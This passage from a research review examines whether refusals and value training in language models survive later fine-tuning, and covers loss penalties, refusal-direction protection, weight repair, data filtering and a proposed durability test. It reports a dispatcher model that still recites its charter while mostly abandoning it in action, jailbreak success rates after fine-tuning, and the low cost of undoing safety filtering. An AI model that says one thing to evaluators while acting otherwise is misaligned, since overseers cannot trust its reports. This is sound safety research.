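Researchers also repeated an earlier experiment with a more realistic test and got a more encouraging result. Model Spec Midtraining trains a model on documents about its intended principles before showing it examples of good conduct. They tested a midtrained Qwen model for harmful behaviour in agentic tasks. With only good examples, its misalignment score was 0.06. When 2% of the examples contradicted the principles, the score rose to 0.31, still well below the 0.65 of a model without the midtraining. At 20%, the benefit disappeared, and the midtrained model scored 0.67, about the same as the original model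 before any of this training.

### Knowing the charter and following it

In conversation, the dispatcher that had switched to profit was almost indistinguishable from the one that still followed the charter. Baines and colleagues quizzed both models on the seven rules, asked them to explain how they would choose a crew, and asked whether a fairness rule should come before profit in ordinary situations, such as choosing between two suppliers. The models gave similar answers throughout, so an evaluator who relied on these questions would not have known that the first model now followed the charter only 13% of the time.

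The dispatcher could still state what it had been taught, but its conduct changed, much as in Khursheed and colleagues' rule-breaking models. Amnesia usually separates knowing from doing in the opposite way. E.P., for example, kept his object habits but couldn't describe them.

A simple explanation for what survived is that each answer in the task examples was one line naming a crew, without reasons. The examples therefore gave the model direct evidence about which crew to choose but none about how to describe the charter. If the later data had instead contained essays praising profit, the model's statements might have changed more than its choices.

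The habit hypothesis predicted a wide gap between what a model says and what it does. There was a gap, but a habit is supposed to be durable, and here the conduct was more fragile than the stated rule. The episode hypothesis was also wrong, because it predicted that the rule and the conduct would disappear together.

We also can't tell whether the model had stopped following the charter in general or only when assigning crews. The contrary examples and the tests of conduct both used the dispatcher's task, whereas the other questions were in ordinary chat. Baines and colleagues could check by giving the model a different job in the same world, one that required it to act on the charter but not to assign crews.

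### When values change during post-training

The four studies mostly treat post-training as a whole. Olmo 3 7B, an open model, makes it possible to study each stage separately because its developers released a version from each one. Researchers gave these versions about 44,000 queries that implicitly set one value against another, then ranked 265 values for each version by how strongly it favoured them.

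The ranking changed most during supervised fine-tuning on instructions and during DPO. Supervised training on reasoning changed it less, and the final reinforcement learning hardly changed it. Supervised fine-tuning made the model favour protective values, such as sensitivity to trauma, and DPO then reversed part of this shift, although the developers had selected the preference data carefully.

Reinforcement learning may have had little effect because it rewarded only answers that a program could check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. In the Gemma dispatcher, however, reinforcement learning greatly weakened the charter's influence, and a reward for bad conduct would presumably have a larger effect.

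For many of the protective values, the answer that best expressed the value was a refusal, so part of the measured change in values was a change in refusing. The researchers wrote new queries to avoid refusals, but the values associated with refusing still tended to rise and fall together.

Training on one value can also change others. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained Olmo 3 and Qwen3 models on single values from Anthropic's constitution and measured the effect on 66 values. How similar two values sounded barely predicted whether training on one would affect the other, with a correlation of 0.05. The best method, which compared the models' internal activity when applying each value, reached 0.45. A dataset can therefore weaken an earlier value even if nothing in it appears to contradict that value.

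### Why the results differ

Differences in the amount of teaching, the later data and the tests make the four studies hard to compare directly.

| Study | Lessons in values | Later training | Main test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | About 5.5 billion tokens throughout pretraining | General post-training, about 4 billion tokens | Choice between two actions | Large advantage remained |
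| *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* | 2.7 billion tokens of reflections from the start | Post-training in the same persona, then 60,000 chemistry examples | Multiple-choice questions | Values weakened, lead remained |
| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | About 5 million tokens after instruction training | 5,000 unrelated examples | Written answers | Advantage disappeared |
| Baines and colleagues | 190 million tokens in midtraining | Instruction training, then 8,192 task examples, 164 of them contrary | Assigning crews | Conduct mostly reversed |

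The amount of training could explain why the first three studies had different results, as elasticity would predict. It doesn't explain the fourth well, because five times as much midtraining made little difference there. The decisive factor in that study was whether later examples contradicted what the model had been taught. The same model still followed the charter after more than 8,000 examples that were compatible with it.

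How early a disposition was learned explains less about whether it survives fine-tuning than either of the other two factors. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* found that early training worked better than late training, but only for values, and Tice and colleagues found little benefit from starting early. The evidence from models is about as mixed as the evidence for Ribot's law in amnesic patients.

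The favourable studies may look better than they should because both tested models with choices between written options. Such tests are closer to the chat questions that failed to reveal the dispatcher's change than to its actual work. The agentic results for Model Spec Midtraining are somewhat reassuring, because teaching principles early also reduced harmful conduct there. Other evidence on conduct is mixed. Baines and colleagues cite Anthropic research in which the benefits of training on constitutional documents persisted through reinforcement learning, and OpenAI research in which the effects of midtraining tended to disappear when models learned to reason.

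The favourable studies also include little training that works against the values taught earlier. Tice and colleagues did fine-tune their models on narrowly harmful data of the kind that causes emergent misalignment, and the good documents in pretraining did not prevent the misalignment.

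## Training and testing for dispositions that last

Developers who want a disposition to survive fine-tuning can change the loss, protect parts of the model's internal activity, choose training examples more carefully, or repair the model afterwards. A different strategy is to delete dangerous material from the pretraining data, which limits the dangerous information the model can provide when it stops refusing.

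### Changing the loss

Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, compared six fine-tuning methods on the same tasks, which included school mathematics and legal reasoning. One was ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Another added a penalty for moving away from the original model, which in its usual form is

L = L_task + λ KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

Here π_θ is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy of the original, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A third method, odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), added a comparison between a better and a worse answer to the supervised loss.

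The researchers then tried five jailbreaks on the fine-tuned models. After 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training, attack success rates were similar for all six methods. The rates diverged between 200,000 and 400,000 tokens, rising most steeply with supervised fine-tuning and DPO. For Llama 3.1 8B trained on mathematics with ORPO, the rate was 8.7% after 800,000 tokens, but the model solved only 60.0% of the problems. With inoculation prompting, the rate was 9.3% and the model solved 73.5%.

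ORPO's low rate may be partly due to its data. The worse answers in its pairs included unsafe ones, so those models got some extra safety training. But DPO used unsafe answers in the same way without the same benefit, so the pairs alone can't explain the result.

Vennemeyer and colleagues measured changes in persona by testing how much the models endorsed statements typical of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. After 400,000 to 800,000 tokens, endorsement had clearly risen with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and inoculation prompting. It did not change significantly with ORPO or the KL penalty, whatever the amount of training. Inoculation prompting therefore partly protected refusals but not the persona, which is further evidence that a model can lose the two separately.

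The KL penalty seems to have had the opposite effect. Averaged over all amounts of mathematics training, jailbreaks succeeded 11.5% of the time against models trained with it, the highest rate of the six methods, compared with 8.5% for supervised fine-tuning and 6.8% for ORPO. In the other three subjects, every method averaged between 10.8% and 12.4%, and the differences were within the margin of error. Vennemeyer and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the penalty slowed the growth in vulnerability to jailbreaks.

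One possible reason is that the penalty compares the two models only on prompts from the new task. It keeps the answers to mathematics questions close to the original model's, and the persona shows in those answers. Those answers don't include refusals of harmful requests, so the penalty constrains refusals only indirectly.

These results come from models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, all trained with LoRA. Full fine-tuning could produce larger changes.

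### Protecting the directions that refusal uses

Elastic weight consolidation protects important weights. *RefusalGuard* instead protects a few directions in a model's internal activity. The researchers first find the directions associated with refusing in the original model. They then freeze its weights and train small edits to its internal states, with a penalty on any part of an edit that lies along those directions:

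L = L_task + λ ‖P(h′ − h)‖²

h is an internal state before the edit, h′ is the state after it, and P keeps only the part of the change that lies along the refusal directions. Suppose the only refusal direction is the first coordinate, and an edit moves a state by (3, 4). The penalty is 9λ, and the move of 4 along the second coordinate adds nothing to it. The model can still learn the new task, as long as its internal states change little along the refusal directions.

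The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on harmless mathematics problems, medical questions or general instructions. After fine-tuning with LoRA, the attack success rate on three sets of harmful requests was between 33% and 39.5%. With the protected method it was between 3.5% and 5.5%, but accuracy on the new task was about two points lower. The gap in accuracy was larger in a stress test that used ten harmful examples, after which the protected model scored 67% on mathematics and the LoRA model scored 76%.

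LoRA changes the weights and the protected method doesn't, so the penalty might not account for all of the improvement. A better comparison varies only λ. Raising it from 0 to 0.5 lowered the attack success rate from 41% to 7%, the rate before fine-tuning, and lowered the usefulness score from 0.781 to 0.749. At the middle setting of 0.1, the attack success rate was 12%, so weaker protection reduced the loss but didn't prevent it.

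This method protects only the directions someone has already identified. Researchers would have to find separate directions for honesty or caution, and a persona may involve too many to protect without blocking the new learning. The method also works only if the person doing the fine-tuning chooses to use it.

### Choosing the examples

Another way to limit the damage is to leave out the examples that would change the model most. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, the researchers calculated the gradient size of each training example and kept the 20% of each batch closest to the median. They trained three models on four tasks in succession: general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. The table gives the attack success rate, averaged over the four stages.

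| Training method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 44.2% | 36.7% | 16.6% |
| Random sample of examples | 31.9% | 31.1% | 11.8% |
| KL penalty | 43.6% | 33.5% | 17.8% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 40.2% | 17.4% | 14.1% |
| Separate directions for each task | 23.3% | 16.5% | 6.8% |
| Examples with medium gradients | 18.3% | 10.2% | 6.0% |
| Examples with small gradients | 13.3% | 8.4% | 3.0% |

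Some of the benefit came from using less data, since a random sample also helped. The rates varied a lot between stages, by around 17 points for Llama with medium gradients, so small differences in the table mean little. But the two gradient methods beat the random sample in all three models.

The KL penalty barely helped, as expected if it mainly protects answers to the new task. Elastic weight consolidation helped one Qwen model considerably but hardly helped Llama. The researchers point out that elastic weight consolidation protects the weights that matter for the tasks, which may not be the ones that matter for refusing.

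In a sample of 10,000 ordinary instructions, the answers with the largest gradients averaged 11.5 tokens, while those with medium gradients averaged 54.6. The content of the large-gradient answers was ordinary, but their brevity clashed with the model's wordy style. This fits the evidence from on-policy training and natural safety answers, where models also forgot less when the answers were closer to what they would have said anyway.

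Selecting examples this way takes 51% more computation. Keeping the examples with the smallest gradients gave the lowest attack success rates but lowered scores on the new tasks by 0.8 to 1.9 points. The method could also fail for a company that wants one-word answers, because it would tend to discard the examples that teach the model to give them.

### Repairing a model afterwards

A company may receive a model that has already lost many of its refusals. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, repair such a model by copying a refusal direction from the original. They find the direction, r, in the same way as a persona vector, using harmful and harmless prompts. Then they change a weight matrix W in the fine-tuned model:

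W′ = W + α r rᵀ Π W

Here α sets the strength of the repair, and Π keeps the part of the layer's output that is most active on harmful prompts. If the layer used to produce the output h, it now produces

h′ = h + α (rᵀ Π h) r

The term in brackets is large when h resembles the outputs for harmful requests, and should be close to zero for ordinary requests. The repair therefore pushes the model towards refusal mainly when a request looks harmful, and it requires no training.

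The repair worked best on a version of Gemma 2 that others had fine-tuned for finance. The attack success rate fell from 21% to 0% for direct harmful requests, and from 71.8% to 7.0% for harmful requests about finance. It helped Llama 2 less. An automated jailbreak that succeeded 62% of the time against the finance version of Llama 2 still succeeded 47% of the time after the repair, and another attack worked just as often as before. False refusals rose by 0.2 percentage points on average, compared with 7.5 to 94 points for five other methods. The repaired Gemma model lost five points on a test of yes-or-no reading questions.

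Chhabra and colleagues also looked at why the medical version of Llama 2 refused less. At the layer they repaired, the signal along the refusal direction was about a quarter weaker than in the original model, almost entirely because earlier layers supplied less of it. This suggests the layer could still pass on a refusal signal when it received one. But without a comparison to a model that was never aligned, the result doesn't show how much of the old disposition remained.

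The main experiments end with the repair, so they don't show whether the restored refusals would survive another round of fine-tuning. A company that updates its model every month might have to repeat the repair each time.

### Removing the knowledge instead

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the pretraining data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their stricter filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the total. Models trained on the filtered data had much less knowledge of the removed subject than a model trained on unfiltered data, and did as well on unrelated tests.

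Fine-tuning on harmless text quickly defeated a safeguard added after pretraining, since ordinary text can make a model stop refusing. It did not bring back the removed knowledge, because it can't supply facts the model never learned. The filtered models also resisted deliberate fine-tuning on the removed subject for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with post-training safeguards.

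This resistance is less impressive when measured in money. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the filtering would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable data and the skill to use it. In their own test, they filtered viral proteins out of the training data for models that predict protein sequences. Restoring the lost performance cost more for larger models, but still only about $80 for one with 3 billion parameters.

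Filtering also fails when the model gets the information another way. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models passages that contained the answers to test questions, and the models answered well. A model with a search tool could find such passages itself.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make the missing knowledge harder to learn. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in and filtered medical documents out of the pretraining text. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, making the model worse at predicting them. A billion-parameter model trained this way later needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The extra steps hardly affected performance on general text but made the model somewhat worse at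 biology, the subject closest to medicine.

These token counts cannot be compared with the 305 million in the other study, because Glarou and Jaggi measured how well smaller models predicted medical text, while O'Brien and colleagues measured answers to specialised questions.

Filtering training data suits knowledge better than dispositions. Removing every document about fraud would not teach a bookkeeping model to report an error in its employer's favour. But filtered models are still useful for studying dispositions, because they are an example of a proper control, a model that was never trained on the material in question. A model whose knowledge has been suppressed regains it in less than a tenth of the training that a filtered model can withstand without learning it, which is good evidence that suppression hid the knowledge without erasing it.

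### A test of durability

The following test applies to refusals, and with different questions it would also work for honesty or caution.

1. Make a control by giving a second copy of the same base model the same instruction training, without the lessons in refusing.
2. Test both models in the format of the original lessons and in new ones, such as code to complete or a job that takes many steps and uses tools.
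3. Measure words and actions separately. Ask whether a request is harmful, then make the request in a new conversation.
4. Fine-tune both models on unrelated material in increasing amounts, such as 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples, and repeat the measurements each time.
5. Once the refusals have fallen to the control's level, retrain both models on the same refusal examples and count how many each needs.

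The tester should also track general knowledge and refusals of harmless requests, and repeat the test at several learning rates.

The amount of fine-tuning matters because a short run can hide differences between methods, as it did for Vennemeyer and colleagues. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) similarly reports that defences against harmful fine-tuning erode as the training continues.

Testers also need to read whole replies. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* examined a Qwen coding model after harmful fine-tuning. For 32 requests, the model was at least 90% likely to open with a refusal, but 22 of the replies went on to give harmful content. Testers also need to measure whether a model recognizes harmful requests separately from whether it complies with them. In the same study, a simple classifier could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the internal states of three fine-tuned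 models, even though those models complied with about 97% or more of the harmful requests.

For the fourth step, we can define retention relative to the control:

R(n) = (s_n − c_n) / (s_0 − c_0)

Here s_n is the trained model's score after n unrelated examples, and c_n is the control's score after the same examples. Subtracting the control's score matters because unrelated training can raise a score by itself, as it did in the experiments on compassion for animals.

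The numbers in the next table are invented. They describe two models that refuse equally often before any further training.

| Invented result | Model A | Model B | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused in chat, at the start | 95% | 95% | 10% |
| Refused in chat after 1,000 unrelated examples | 90% | 55% | 10% |
| Refused in chat after 10,000 unrelated examples | 80% | 30% | 10% |
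| Harmful steps declined when using tools, at the start | 85% | 35% | 5% |
| Harmful requests described as harmful, after 10,000 examples | 96% | 94% | 92% |
| Refusal examples needed to go from 10% back to 90% | 8 | 38 | 40 |
| Examples needed to reverse a rule taught by mistake | 400 | 20 | Not taught |

After training on 10,000 unrelated examples, Model A retains (80 − 10) / (95 − 10), or 82%, of its advantage over the control, while Model B retains 24%. Once both models refuse no more often than the control, Model A needs 80% fewer examples than the control to relearn refusal. Model B needs only 5% fewer, so its original training has almost no remaining effect.

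The two models would have looked equally safe at the start on a test of refusals in chat, but the test with tools would already have shown a difference, much as the sorting test showed the limits of what E.P. and G.P. had learned. Asking the models about harm would not have revealed the difference, because even the control describes nearly all the requests correctly.

Published experiments cover only parts of this test. The studies of the four methods above mostly measure refusals in written replies, and they don't compare relearning with a control that never learned to refuse.

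### The cost of durability

The last row of the invented table shows a disadvantage of Model A. Suppose the developer accidentally taught both models to refuse questions about chess. Correcting this takes 20 examples for Model B and 400 for Model A. Training changes the weights in the same way whether it is removing a good disposition or a bad one, so if a model's good dispositions are hard to remove, its bad ones may be too.

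Several researchers have argued for safeguards that last. O'Brien and colleagues stress that once a model's weights are public, anyone can modify it and the developer can't recall it. Glarou and Jaggi argue that developers should make unwanted abilities hard to acquire when they design the base model, rather than leave this to later stages. Both papers concern dangerous knowledge, but the argument extends to values, because companies fine-tune models all the time and few will test for honesty after each update. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained for lasting good conduct, which limited the damage from later training on bad medical advice.

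One argument for keeping models correctable is that developers make mistakes. The results of Del Pinal and colleagues and of Liu and colleagues suggest that the wider effects of training on values are hard to predict. A developer might therefore learn only after release that a model is too cautious to answer innocent medical questions, and would then want that caution to be easy to adjust.

A lasting disposition also gives lasting influence to whoever chose it, so the harder the choice is to reverse, the more it matters who makes it. *Position* (2026) warns that the filtering used for safety can also suppress information that someone merely finds unwelcome. Filtering public datasets could even shape other developers' models without their knowledge.

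Some designs avoid part of the conflict by keeping sensitive material separate from the rest of the model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that keeps its weights private could filter dangerous knowledge out of its model and let trusted users look it up in a separate database. Maiwald and colleagues describe research that confines such knowledge to a small set of weights, which a developer can remove to produce a second, safer version. Both approaches let the developer change who has access without retraining the model. Neither would work for honesty, because a model should be honest with everyone.

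How best to protect a disposition depends largely on who controls the later training. A KL penalty, protected refusal directions and careful selection of examples all act during fine-tuning, and whoever runs it can switch them off. They guard against accidental loss while still allowing deliberate correction, which suits a company that keeps its weights private. They don't stop someone who has downloaded a model from removing its safeguards. That requires safeguards that are themselves hard to train away, and none of the methods tested so far distinguishes between an attacker and a developer correcting a mistake. A developer who has kept an earlier version can return to it and train again, but this doesn't change copies that other people already have.

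Willingness to accept correction is a disposition, and fine-tuning could weaken it like any other. Developers have good reason to make it the most durable one, because a model that keeps it will not work against attempts to fix the rest. To apply the same test, a tester could fine-tune the model on 10,000 unrelated examples, give it a long task, interrupt it with a revised instruction or an order to stop, and check whether it still complies.
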